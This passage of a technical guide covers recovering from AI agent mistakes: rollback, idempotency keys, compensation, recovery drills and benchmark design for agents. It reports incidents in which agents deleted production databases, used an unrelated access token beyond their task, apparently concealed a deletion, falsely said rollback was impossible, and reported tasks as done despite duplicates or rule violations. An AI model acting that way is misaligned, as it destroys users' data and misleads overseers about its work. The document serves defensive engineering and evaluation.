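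The best competitor was always Reflexion, in which the model writes down lessons but the software doesn't restore the state. Reflexion also beat the complete method in one of the nine comparisons, on questions with Qwen3.8-27B (52.63% to 50.66%). On the science experiments with DeepSeek-V3, the model reached 67.89% without any recovery method, 69.37% with rollback alone, 70.48% with lessons alone, and 76.75% with the complete method, so each half alone added only less than 3 percentage points.

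Rolling back more often doesn't help by itself, because a poorly chosen rollback discards correct work. GA-Rollback, an earlier method, returned to a previous state about three times per science task, compared with about once for the new method. With DeepSeek-V3, GA-Rollback's average success rate was 47.72%, 15 percentage points lower than with no recovery method.

None of these experiments included a colleague editing the same data while the agent worked. They are good evidence for restoring the agent's context together with its work and keeping a short note, but they don't show that an agent can choose a safe restore point in a shop, where going back to 10:00 would also undo other people's later changes. There, the software should undo the agent's own changes and let an employee decide whether to undo anything else.

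### Recovery in real incidents

The Replit incident of July 2025 involved a false report and also tested recovery. According to the account published by SaaStr, the company that lost the data, Replit's agent got empty results from database queries and then ran destructive commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. The team had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything. SaaStr writes that the agent tried to conceal the deletion, but doesn't explain how the team noticed it.

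Accounts differ on how the data was restored after the agent said a rollback was impossible. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, the company's founder, Jason Lemkin, wrote that "the rollback did work", but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. Lemkin's own words are the better evidence. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback, so it had no basis for its answer.

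The missing safeguard was a separate development database; SaaStr hadn't realised that its test version and live application shared one. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases. The Stack also quotes him pointing to backups and a one-click restore.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's production database in April 2026. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate version of the application for tests. When it ran into a problem with login details, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk, at the hosting company Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and, with a single request,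 deleted the volume that contained the production database. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

The deletion took nine seconds, and Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. Detecting it quickly didn't help, because the request had taken effect immediately. Railway's regular backups were on the same volume and appeared to be gone too. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and its customers spent Saturday rebuilding their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Customers who had joined in the past three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment service Stripe kept charging them.

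Crane wrote this before the database was recovered. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Railway also keeps off-site disaster copies, and it recovered the database with all its data. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) dates the recovery to two days after the deletion, but it also wrongly states that Anthropic operates Cursor, so its details need some caution.

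The first of two missing safeguards was a token with narrow permissions. The agent's token could delete everything in the account. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could delete databases. He writes that Railway offered no way to restrict tokens, whereas Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but the process of creating one didn't make the choice obvious.

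The second was a delay. A person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but when a program sent the same command, Railway deleted the volume immediately. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer had lost a volume this way and asked for help in a forum thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee replied that the 48 hours applied only to deletions on the website. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to deletions by programs, as it announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026).

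*Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026) describes a third case, in which a team used the new delay. While cleaning up its Railway volumes in the summer of 2026, the team accidentally deleted one that a development database still needed. No agent seems to have been involved. The team noticed in time and attached the volume to a service, but the command let it attach the volume only to a service it hadn't chosen. Railway listed the volume as "Ready", with 1,689 megabytes of data and a deletion date in July, but the team couldn't open it. The team lacked practice in using the safeguard, and it still didn't have its data back when it asked for help.

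Agents continue to delete data, but later cases are poorly documented. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The only source was a Reddit post that its author had since removed. If the numbers are right, someone watching the screen could have saved at most some of the files.

### A recovery drill

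A team can run a drill to find such gaps before an agent's mistake exposes them. The drill should use a full copy of the shop with invented customers and no connection to the real payment and email services. One person damages the copy, and another, who doesn't know in advance what the damage will be, repairs it.

1. The first person writes down the correct final result. For order 1043, this is three mugs and a poster in a parcel that fits them, for $44, delivered to the office.
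2. The same person makes the wrong change with the agent's own credentials and tools. In the first round, they remove the poster instead of the lamp. In a later round, they delete the whole database, along with every backup that the credentials can reach.
3. Other employees keep working for 20 minutes. They add the third mug, switch to the small box and create a few new orders.
4. The second person receives only the customer's complaint, "Where is my poster?", and the clock starts.
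5. They stop the agent and hold back packing and payments. Before restoring anything, they save the damaged state, because the restore may go wrong too.
6. They restore the earlier data into a separate copy. They follow the provider's written instructions and don't rely on what the agent says is possible.
7. They compare the restored copy with the damaged state, decide which later changes to keep, and correct the live order.
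8. They restart the agent with its restored conversation and the note about the failed attempt, and give it the customer's original request again.

The team should measure how long it took to stop the agent, how long until the order was correct, and how many good edits were lost. The drill fails if the third mug is missing, the poster is in the small box, or the new orders have disappeared. It also fails if the application's code doesn't work with the restored data, or if the agent removes the poster again.

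The drill round with the deleted database should cover every route an agent could use to delete it. At Railway in early April 2026, a drill on the website alone would have succeeded, but a drill with the token would have exposed the missing delay and shown the owner of PocketOS what that token could do.

The team should repeat the drill when it changes its database, its hosting company or the agent's permissions, and a different person should do the repair each time. If nobody but the developer who built the backup system can restore the shop, the team should improve the instructions and run the drill again.

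## Retries and effects that cannot be undone

Suppose the lamp has been removed from order 1043 and the agent asks the payment service to charge the customer's card $32. The service takes the money, but the connection drops before its confirmation arrives. The agent gets a timeout, treats this as a failed charge and retries, so the customer pays $64. Engineers call this a lost acknowledgement. A timeout shows only that no answer came back. The charge may have failed or gone through, or the request may still be on its way.

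Restoring the order from a snapshot doesn't return the second $32, because the money is outside the shop. What the shop can do depends on the kind of effect:

| Kind of effect | Example | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A new delivery address | Write the old address back |
| Compensatable | A charge of $32 | Refund it, although the customer's bank statement still shows both entries |
| Irreversible | An email saying that the parcel is on its way | None, because a correction is only a second email |

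Whether a retry is safe also depends on when the failure happened. If the connection failed before the service changed anything, a retry is safe. If the service failed during the change, it may have completed only part of it, such as a charge without an order number. If the service finished the change but the acknowledgement was lost, a retry repeats the change.

### How often agents recover

An agent that fails a task after a fault may have been unable to do the task anyway. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, therefore ran every task twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault. They measured recovery only in the pairs where the normal run succeeded:

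conditional recovery rate = P(success with the fault | success without the fault)

A run counted as a success only if it reached the goal with no duplicate and no missing effect.

The main study used 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription, making a wire transfer and paging an engineer. In each faulted run, the service carried out a change and the agent never received the confirmation. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, worked in two agent frameworks with three recovery methods and 20 seeds, which makes 2,880 pairs. Without the fault, 2,406 runs succeeded. Of these, 1,124 also succeeded with it:

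1,124 / 2,406 = 46.7%

| Recovery method | Conditional recovery rate | Trials with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Naive retry (send the call again, up to three times) | 42.77% | 53.33% |
| Retry with an idempotency key | 53.49% | 45.42% |
| Retry with a local record of calls | 43.89% | 51.67% |

The local record barely helped because it contained only what the agent had sent, and the method had no way to ask the service what had happened. The modest average for idempotency keys conceals a sharp split between services:

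| Workflow | What the service does with a repeat | Recovery, naive retry | Recovery, with key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription renewal | Recognises the key | 40% | 100% |
| Wire transfer | Recognises the key | 65% | 100% |
| Git release tag | Rejects a second tag with the same name | 100% | 100% |
| Five others, including the page to an engineer | Carries it out again | 0% | 0% |

Keys brought full recovery in workflows whose service supported them and had no effect in the rest. The five unprotected workflows account for 400 of the 512 trials in which naive retry produced a duplicate. Naive retry's 53.33% duplicate rate therefore depends heavily on which services the researchers included and isn't a general rate for agents. With only 12 workflows, the overall advantage of keys over naive retry wasn't statistically significant.

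Two commercial models recovered even less often in the same 12 workflows. With naive retry, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered in 21.1% and 21.9% of cases and produced duplicates in 65.6% and 51.3% of trials, respectively. Keys raised recovery to about 33% for both. When Sah and colleagues made every service support keys, recovery rose to 97.2% (741 of 762) and there were no duplicates. In 17 of the 21 remaining failures, the model gave an invalid response before calling any tool.

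The researchers also moved the fault to different moments. On four workflows with several steps, the commercial models recovered at these rates:

| Recovery method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Fault after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Retry with an idempotency key | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Check the state, then retry if needed | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

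After an interrupted change, checking helped in only one workflow, which switches a website to a new version. The check showed that the new version was already running, so the agent skipped that step and redirected visitors. In the Git workflow, a leftover lock file blocked the next command, and the agent had no suitable way to remove it. In the other two workflows, the check couldn't detect the half-finished work. To let agents recover from partial changes, a team has to make those changes visible and provide an operation that finishes or removes them.

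### Requests that are still on their way

In the naive retry tests, the software sent the call again without first checking the service. Current models do better when they can decide for themselves what to do. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services for payments, email, tickets and similar work. The six strongest models almost always checked the service after a timeout, and they duplicated only 0.5% of the writes whose confirmation had been lost. The instructions asked the models to do everything exactly once. When that request was removed for a different group of six models, which included weaker ones, their duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% in cases that a check could have resolved.

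Checking fails if the first request is merely late. The agent looks for the charge, finds nothing and sends a new one, and then both arrive. The same strong models produced duplicates in 56% of these cases. Li proves that better reasoning can't solve this problem. Suppose an agent always completes the task within time *T* when the first request has truly disappeared, and a completed charge becomes visible after a delay *λ*. If the first request is instead late by

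*δ* > *T* + *λ*

the agent sees exactly the same thing as if the request had disappeared. It therefore sends the charge again, and the customer pays twice.

Waiting before checking works if the service guarantees a maximum delay. When late requests always took 90 seconds, software that waited 120 seconds before checking got 99% of runs right. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour got only 84% right. Agents that could attach an idempotency key to every write got 92% right without any added wait, because the service ignores a late request once it has handled another with the same key.

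Keys also protect against a network that delivers one request twice. The agent receives a normal success response and has no reason to check for a duplicate, so only a key in the original request can help. When most services had no keys, the strong models produced duplicates in 74% of these cases.

Developers should also look for retries below the model, because many network libraries automatically repeat a request after a timeout. When Li added this behaviour, the share of runs in which every effect happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the library duplicated the write before the model saw anything. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate, so developers cannot rely on the final message to find the problem.

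### A key for the intended operation

An idempotency key works only if the retry carries the same key as the original request. Suppose the software computes the key from the model's request, and a refund request includes a reason. The model first writes "lamp removed" and, after a timeout, "customer no longer wants the lamp". The two reasons produce different keys, so the service refunds $40 twice. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe this problem with reworded requests.

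The method of Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues has this weakness because it computes the key from the agent's name, the type of action, the content and the current time period, so a retry in the next period gets a new key. Keys based on content can also cause a service to treat two separate operations as one. Sah and colleagues treat identical calls within a task as the same operation. If an agent refunded two mugs separately at $12 each, such a key could make the service ignore the second refund.

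In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied naturally occurring failures in recorded runs of AppWorld. In each case, an agent's code stopped with an error after some of its writes had taken effect, and the agent then rewrote the code and continued. Of the 143 cases with a clear outcome, 30 ended with additional harm. After correcting for how the cases were sampled, the estimated rate was 24.6%. Twenty of the 30 involved duplicates. The other ten involved deleted data or new mistakes, such as ordering the wrong product, which idempotency keys are not designed to catch.

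A key computed from the content would have recognised every harmful write in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful cases, depending on how strictly the software compared the calls. In 30 cases, it would also have matched writes that the task required, such as adding a product again after emptying the cart. Most of the runs came from older models or a single small one, and almost all the confirmed cases involved a shopping app, so the rates may differ for other models and apps.

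Letting the model choose the key is risky as well. In a pilot with 17 cases, Trofimov and Novikov asked a small model to label each operation, but it gave repeated operations new labels, and harm didn't measurably fall. They also cite a study in which agents changed the key in 29 of 66 recoveries. After a late request, Li's agents reused the original key in 432 retries, none of which caused a duplicate, and invented a new key in only 2, both of which caused duplicates. Much of the difference may be because Li's agents repeated single calls with a documented field for the key, while the pilot's agent rewrote whole blocks of code.

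The shop's software should create the key itself, before the first request, and store it with the order. For the lamp, the key could be `order-1043/remove-lamp/refund`. Every attempt at this refund gets the same key, even if the model words the request differently. A later refund for a mug gets a different key. If a request arrives with a key that was already used but a different amount, the service should reject it, as the payment company Stripe does.

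*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses the position in the run as the key instead, as in `run-42/step-9`. That identifies a retry of step nine, but an agent that makes a new plan might reach the same refund at step twelve, which would have a different key. *Mnemosyne* (2026) ties the key to what the customer owes. In its example, an agent tries to charge a hotel deposit again under a new payment key, and the system rejects the charge because that deposit already has a payment. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) has a simpler method, which lets developers pick the fields that form the key. The shop would include the order and the item but leave out the reason.

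Even a good key stops preventing duplicates once the service deletes it. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) points out that the longest possible delay between two attempts must be shorter than the time the service keeps keys. If a service keeps keys for 24 hours and the shop retries Friday's charge on Monday, the customer pays twice. A key also can't help if the retry goes to a different payment company. In tests for *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026), software that had lost its records after a restart used another supplier and duplicated the effect every time. With a saved record, it went back to the original supplier, but that prevented a duplicate only if the supplier recognised repeats.

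### What to do after an unclear result

The software should save the intended charge and its key before sending anything, so that it has a record of what to look for after a crash. Recognising repeats isn't enough on its own. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) reports that removing the step that checks the outcome with the service left uncertain outcomes unresolved, even though the service still blocked duplicates.

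After a timeout, the software asks the payment service about the charge and acts on the answer:

| Answer | The service recognises the key | The service doesn't use keys |
|---|---|---|
| The charge exists | Don't retry | Don't retry |
| The charge doesn't exist | Retry with the same key | Retry only if the first request can no longer arrive. Otherwise hand over to a person. |
| Unclear or no answer | Retry with the same key | Hand over to a person |

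When a change has several parts, such as refunds for three items, the software should check whether each part was completed and repeat only the missing ones.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested a similar rule on simulated services that timed out, showed changes late or carried out only part of a request. One task was to activate a customer account and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault level, an agent that retried without checking produced duplicates in 72% of runs and completed 64% of the tasks. With the check, the agent produced duplicates in 20% of runs and completed every task. Each figure comes from only 25 runs.

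In a separate test, agents that checked but never retried had fewer duplicates than agents that checked and then retried if necessary (about 20% versus 28%), and they completed more tasks. The difference is too small to show that retrying is a bad idea, but each extra attempt is another chance for something to go wrong. Not retrying was always safe in the UndoBench tests with lost acknowledgements because the change had always gone through, but in a real shop it would sometimes leave an order unpaid.

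Applications should hand doubtful retries to a person more often than they do. When a service in Li's tests had no way to look up past writes, the strong models asked a person in 87% of cases and produced duplicates in 13%. When they could look up writes immediately, they relied on the lookup and produced duplicates in 28%. Promising the model a safety check can also increase duplicates. After Li's software displayed a message that it would check before any retry, GPT-6 Sol asked a person about late requests in 3% of cases instead of 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The shop's software should make the handover itself and give the employee the key, the amount, the time of each attempt and the service's last response.

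### Compensation

Some tasks fail permanently after several of their effects have already happened. Suppose the customer wants order 1043 delivered today. The shop charges a $15 express fee and books a courier, but the warehouse can't pack the order in time. The fee and the courier booking now serve no purpose.

In 1987, the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga for long tasks of this kind. A saga splits the task into steps *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, and pairs each step with a compensating action *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on. If the step after *Tₖ* fails, the software compensates the completed steps in reverse order:

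*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tₖ*, *Cₖ*, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

Here the saga cancels the courier and then refunds the $15. The saga guarantees that the task either finishes or has all its completed steps offset, provided every compensation succeeds. Others can see the completed steps before they are offset, so the courier may already have turned down another job.

SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the saga pattern to agents. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a system in which a language model plans the whole task, a person approves the plan, and a model turns it into code with a compensating action for each step. The guarantee then depends on whether a model found the right action and the right inputs for it.

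Perera and colleagues couldn't get SagaLLM's published code to run, so they compared a modified version with their own system, RAC, which logs each tool call and uses the log to compensate. Both succeeded in at least 97% of customer service tasks, counting runs in which the agent correctly declined the task. The researchers then added three problems with failures that the instructions didn't mention, and ran each three times. RAC handled 8 of the 9 runs and SagaLLM 4. In one additional test without cost limits, SagaLLM kept replanning and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. The comparison favours RAC because its developers chose the problems and repaired SagaLLM themselves.

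STRATUS, by Chen, Pan and colleagues, repairs faults in cloud services. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), STRATUS saves a checkpoint before each group of actions and measures the severity of the problem afterwards. If the severity has increased, an undo agent reverses the actions from a list. This is meant to prevent any group of actions from leaving the service worse off, but it covers only damage that the measure detects and the undo agent can reverse. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) notes that the evidence for such practices comes mainly from test systems and code repositories.

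POLAR looks for a way back before the agent acts. A developer describes how each tool can be reversed, and the software gives each reversing step a score from 0 to 1. The score of the whole way back is that of its weakest step:

*φ*(*π*) = min *φ*(*u*), over all steps *u* in the way back *π*

If restoring an address scores 1, refunding a fee 0.85 and recalling an email 0, a plan that involves all three gets a score of 0. POLAR blocks any plan that scores below 0.80. This ensures only that someone has described how to undo the changes, because the software never tests the undo steps.

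Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models in three areas of customer service. It raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and area. Scores rose for four of the six models on airline tasks but fell for five of the six in retail, where POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which are hard to reverse but are what customers ask for. A version that blocked almost every change to the airline's data did about as well as the full system, so the gains may come from refusing more often rather than from judging reversibility well. The task scores don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented. A shop could use a reversibility score to decide when to ask for confirmation instead of refusing the request.

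*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) runs compensatable actions immediately and reverses them if the task fails, but it holds irreversible ones back until the task commits, as Cordon does with its outbox. In 500 trials where the task failed, so no email should have gone out, Atomix sent none and a plain saga sent 400. Both delivered all the emails in 500 successful tasks.

The researchers also ran GPT-4.1 on 30 retail tasks with a 30% chance of a fault in each call. Atomix completed 17 tasks without leftover or duplicate effects. Restarting from checkpoints achieved this on 16, but it sent 200 of the 500 unwanted emails in the other test.

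### When the compensation is missing or fails

A developer who knows the shop should write the compensating actions, because a model may not know that a cancellation after noon costs $5 or that a refund for a gift should go to the person who paid. A model can guess that `cancel_courier` reverses `book_courier`, and in Perera and colleagues' tests, RAC did about as well with pairs a model had found as with pairs people had supplied.

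Missing entries are more dangerous, because RAC assumes that a tool has no side effects if it finds no compensating action for it. If the tool that issues gift cards had no entry, the customer would keep the card after a failed order. The shop should treat every unlisted tool as irreversible and hold back its effects. A wrong label does similar damage. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the email tool as reversible, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 unwanted emails.

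Before compensating for an action, the software also has to check whether the action took effect. If the $15 charge timed out and never went through, crediting the customer $15 gives money away. The refund's acknowledgement can also be lost, so the refund needs its own key and the same check before a retry.

Sometimes a compensation fails permanently, for example because the customer has closed the card account. RAC's published procedure stops at the first failed compensation and reports the error, so earlier steps may not be undone. Atomix marks the effect as unresolved and passes it to the operator. If a task has to send two emails and the second fails permanently, Atomix can't unsend the first and can only record which one went out.

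If the refund for order 1043 fails, the software should still cancel the courier. It should continue with every compensating action that doesn't depend on the failed one, keep the order marked as unresolved and create a task for an employee, who can arrange a bank transfer. Until then, the software has to tell the customer that the $15 is still outstanding.

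## Measuring how often a system fails

After adding checks, idempotency keys and compensating actions, the shop still doesn't know how many orders come out wrong. To find out, its team has to run the agent on many requests for which the team already knows the correct outcome.

### Building the test

The test needs a copy of the shop that a program can reset. Before every run, the program restores the same customers, orders and date, so that no run depends on the one before. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem with leftover data in KernelBench, a test in which agents write programs for graphics cards. KernelBench left the correct results in the card's memory, where an agent's program could read them instead of computing its own.

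The requests can come from templates such as "take the {item} off and send it to {address}". For each one, the team writes down the correct end state and a reference solution, which is ordinary code that makes the right calls. If the reference solution fails, the test is broken. The same request can test different abilities, depending on the situation:

| Situation | Correct end state | Correct report |
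|---|---|---|
| The order is open. | No lamp, $32, office | The change is done. |
| The warehouse has packed the order. | No change | It's too late to change the order. |
| The order contains two different lamps. | No change until the customer picks one | A question about which lamp |
| The customer has paid, and the confirmation of the refund gets lost. | No lamp, $32, office, one refund of $40 | The refund's actual status |

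The oracle reads the final state from the database and compares it with the expected one, including everything that should have stayed the same. This is the comparison of *E* and *O* again, with the test's author supplying *E*. If several end states are correct, the oracle must accept any of them.

The starting data must also contain something the agent could damage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* deliberately includes such data in its tasks. In one task, the user wants to forward Alice's email, but two of her messages have the same subject. In another, the user wants to move a meeting whose guests include external partners, and the agent fails if it sends them new invitations without permission. The shop's test could give the customer a second order containing a lamp.

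A program can vary the data further. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) presents DigiWorld, a set of purpose-built apps whose data, visual theme and interface state change independently. There are too many combinations to check by hand, so software filters out tasks that are impossible or that an agent would pass trivially.

To test how well an agent recovers from faults, the test software drops a confirmation, delays a reading or edits the order while the agent is working. It should run each request with and without the fault, as UndoBench does.

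The truth of the agent's report needs its own score:

| | True report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| **Right state** | The order is correct and the customer knows it. | The agent says the lamp is still on the order, so the customer asks again. |
| **Wrong state** | The customer knows that the address change failed. | The customer waits at the office for a parcel that is going home. |

If a score is based only on the state, both cases in the bottom row count as the same failure, although the customer can do something about the first.

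### AppWorld and tau2-bench

AppWorld contains simplified versions of nine everyday apps, including Amazon, Gmail and the payment app Venmo. It has 750 tasks from 250 templates, called scenarios. According to *ProST* (2025), an average task involves 1.8 apps and 9.8 calls to their functions. According to *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), each scenario has a three-part program. The setup creates the starting data. The evaluation compares the databases before and after the run to check that all the expected changes happened and no others did. The solution shows that an agent can complete the task.

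AppWorld-UL adds 516 tasks in which the agent needs something from the user. In one, the user's brother has asked for several products and sent money for them through Venmo, but the amount doesn't match the price. The brother forgot to mention a paper shredder, so an agent that orders the listed products fails. The agent has to tell the user about the mismatch. A language model plays the user and can give only the answers prepared for that task. Chen and colleagues reviewed 312 of the simulated user's replies and found 4 wrong ones.

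The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, completed 48.6% of these tasks and asked every necessary question. GPT-5.5 reached 41.8%. With the missing information in its prompt, GPT-5.5 completed 78.1%. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in recognising what to ask. Some agents never noticed that information was missing, and others noticed but made it up.

Tau2-bench also has a simulated user, and in its telecom tasks that user has tools too. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, build each telecom task from three kinds of function. In a simple case:

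1. `set_airplane_mode(True)` creates the problem by putting the customer's phone in airplane mode.
2. `toggle_airplane_mode()` solves it. Only the customer can call this function, so the agent has to explain what to do.
3. `assert_service_status("connected")` checks the result.

A program generated 2,285 tasks by combining such problems, and the benchmark uses 114 of them. For each task, the program confirmed that the full solution works and that it fails when part of it is left out.

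The airline and retail tasks compare the final database with the correct one, so an extra write makes the agent fail. The telecom tasks check only the listed conditions, so an agent that also switched on roaming for no reason would still pass unless one of those conditions covered roaming. A shop should therefore compare the whole final state with the correct one.

These are some of the more recent scores:

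| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, original tasks | GPT-5.5 | 85.3% of tasks, and every variant in 70.6% of scenarios |
| AppWorld-UL | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% of tasks, and every variant in 30.2% of scenarios |
| Tau-bench, text tasks, March 2026 | Models that reason before answering | About 85% |
| Tau-bench, banking, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% on one attempt, 20.6% on four out of four |

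The first row probably covers only 102 tasks, because its percentages match 87 of 102 tasks and 24 of 34 scenarios, and Chen and colleagues built their benchmark from 34 scenarios. The third row comes from *τ³-Bench*, an update by Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark. The last row comes from a summary of Sierra's figures by the software company ZenML.

Scores on the older tasks have risen quickly. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49% of the telecom tasks. In the later runs that Advani analysed, eight models solved an average of 89% of the telecom tasks and 78% of the airline and retail tasks. The new banking tasks are harder because the agent has to find the bank's rules in 698 documents. But even when Sierra gave GPT-5.2 the exact documents it needed, the model completed only about 40% of the tasks.

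### Scoring an edit by reversing it

Writing a correct end state for every task takes a lot of work, especially for long documents. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids this in its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, by pairing each edit with its reversal. For example, a model splits a charity's accounts into one file per type of expense. In a new session, it merges the files back into one, in date order. If the model made no mistakes, the result is equivalent to the original.

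If *s* is the original document, *x*→ the edit, *x*← its reversal and *M* the model, then:

*t* = *M*(*s*; *x*→)

*ŝ* = *M*(*t*; *x*←)

score = sim(*s*, *ŝ*)

The function sim returns 1 for equivalent documents and less for damaged ones. Each of the 52 fields, from crystallography to recipes, has its own version. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot.

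Laban and colleagues tested 19 models on real documents of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens. Each run chained ten round trips, or 20 edits:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |

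The first three, the frontier models of the time, lost 25% on average, compared with about 50% across all 19. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 looked equally good after two edits but ended 16 points apart, so a short test can't replace a long one.

The damage came in large drops. Round trips that lost at least 10 points accounted for more than 80% of GPT-5.4's losses, and 55% of its runs contained at least one. Someone who spot-checks a few edits could easily see only good ones. The damage also varied by field. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models lost almost nothing, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% or more in only 11 of the 52 fields.

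Further experiments changed one condition at a time:

- **Tools:** Four GPT models did worse when they could read and write files and run code, by 6 points on average. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%.
- **Document size:** GPT-5.4 finished at 91.4% with documents of 1,000 tokens and at 59.9% with 10,000.
- **Distractor files:** Each task came with related documents that the model didn't need. Without them, GPT-5.4 finished at 77.8% instead of 71.5%.

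The result for tools is consistent with the advice to let code apply a stated change. The four models had only basic tools and wrote files themselves more often than they used code. The tasks also required reading and judgement, so a short script could rarely complete a whole task.

A round trip can miss some errors. Suppose the edit moves the lamp in order 1043 to a separate list, and the reversal puts it back. A model gets a perfect score if it moves the poster by mistake and then puts it back, or if it does nothing. To see how often models skipped all or part of an edit, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge 12,409 single edits. In 93.8%, the model had attempted at least part of the instruction, but in 16.7% it had attempted only part, which may have made the edit easier to reverse.

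DELEGATE-52 measures how well content survives repeated editing. Its method can't show whether the edit or the reversal caused the damage, and it excludes changes that can't be reversed, such as a plain deletion. The "25%" is based on a weighted score and doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong. The shop still needs a way to check whether a change matches what the customer asked for.

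GPT-5.4, the newest model in the published results, came out in March 2026, 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, which finished at 14.7%. Later models such as GPT-6 Astra may therefore lose much less than 25%. The benchmark is public, so a team can run it on the model it plans to use.

### Errors in the test

The airline tasks in the original tau-bench included impossible requests, such as changing a ticket whose rules forbid changes, for which the correct outcome was an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent running on GPT-4o had passed 35%.

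A shop's test needs requests that the agent should refuse, but the team should score these separately and require the agent to explain each refusal correctly. The team should also test an agent that does nothing and publish its score beside the others. If that agent scores 38%, a score of 60% for the real agent looks much less impressive.

The oracle needs testing as well. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of document editing, planted five kinds of error in the results of 36 tasks, such as damage to content that should have stayed the same. The oracle caught 174 of the 180 errors. At least one of the six it missed was harmless because it affected only a display setting. *Veritas* (2026) similarly tested the official checks for airline and banking tasks from tau2-bench. On some tasks, the checks caught only 53% of slightly wrong solutions on average, and on others they couldn't distinguish a correct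 run from doing nothing.

Other faults make good agents fail. The leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory rules. Sierra has since corrected many tasks, so scores from before and after aren't directly comparable. *Veritas* ran the reference solutions of Terminal-Bench, a test of work on the command line, and 22 of 66 failed their own tests. The computers used may have caused the failures, rather than the solutions, but an agent tested on them would have failed too.

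The simulated user can also cause failures. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated user in the retail tasks had an error rate of 40%, including 12% critical errors. The rates were 16% and 6% in the telecom tasks, where the user's tools limit what it can do.

Even a setting outside the tasks can reverse a result. Davineni's early limit on output length made Claude Sonnet 5 look almost useless at rewriting files. In December 2025, the maintainers of another leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, removed an agent's results because its instructions contained examples from the test. The team should read the logs of some passes as well as failures, starting with easy tasks that every agent fails and hard tasks that a weak agent passes.

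### Correct results that broke the rules

Suppose the shop requires the agent to get the customer's approval before changing a paid order. An agent that removes the lamp without asking still reaches the correct end state, so the oracle accepts the run.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such cases among successful runs of tau-bench. A judge model, GPT-5, read each run and checked six things: whether the agent followed the rules, described them correctly, did what it said it had done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Between 27% and 78% of the successes, depending on the model and the task area, failed at least one check. For the retail tasks, the results were:

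| | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct end state | 79% | 61% | 68% |
| Correct end state and all six checks passed | 58% | 27% | 16% |

Mistral beat Kimi on the end state but fell behind it once violations counted. In the airline tasks, it invented prices and flight details.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline cases that the judge had flagged and confirmed about 94 to 95% of them. They didn't check the unflagged successes in the same way, so the judge may have missed some violations. They also count every violation equally, though a misquoted rule is less serious than a forbidden refund. The models in the study were already old by late 2026.

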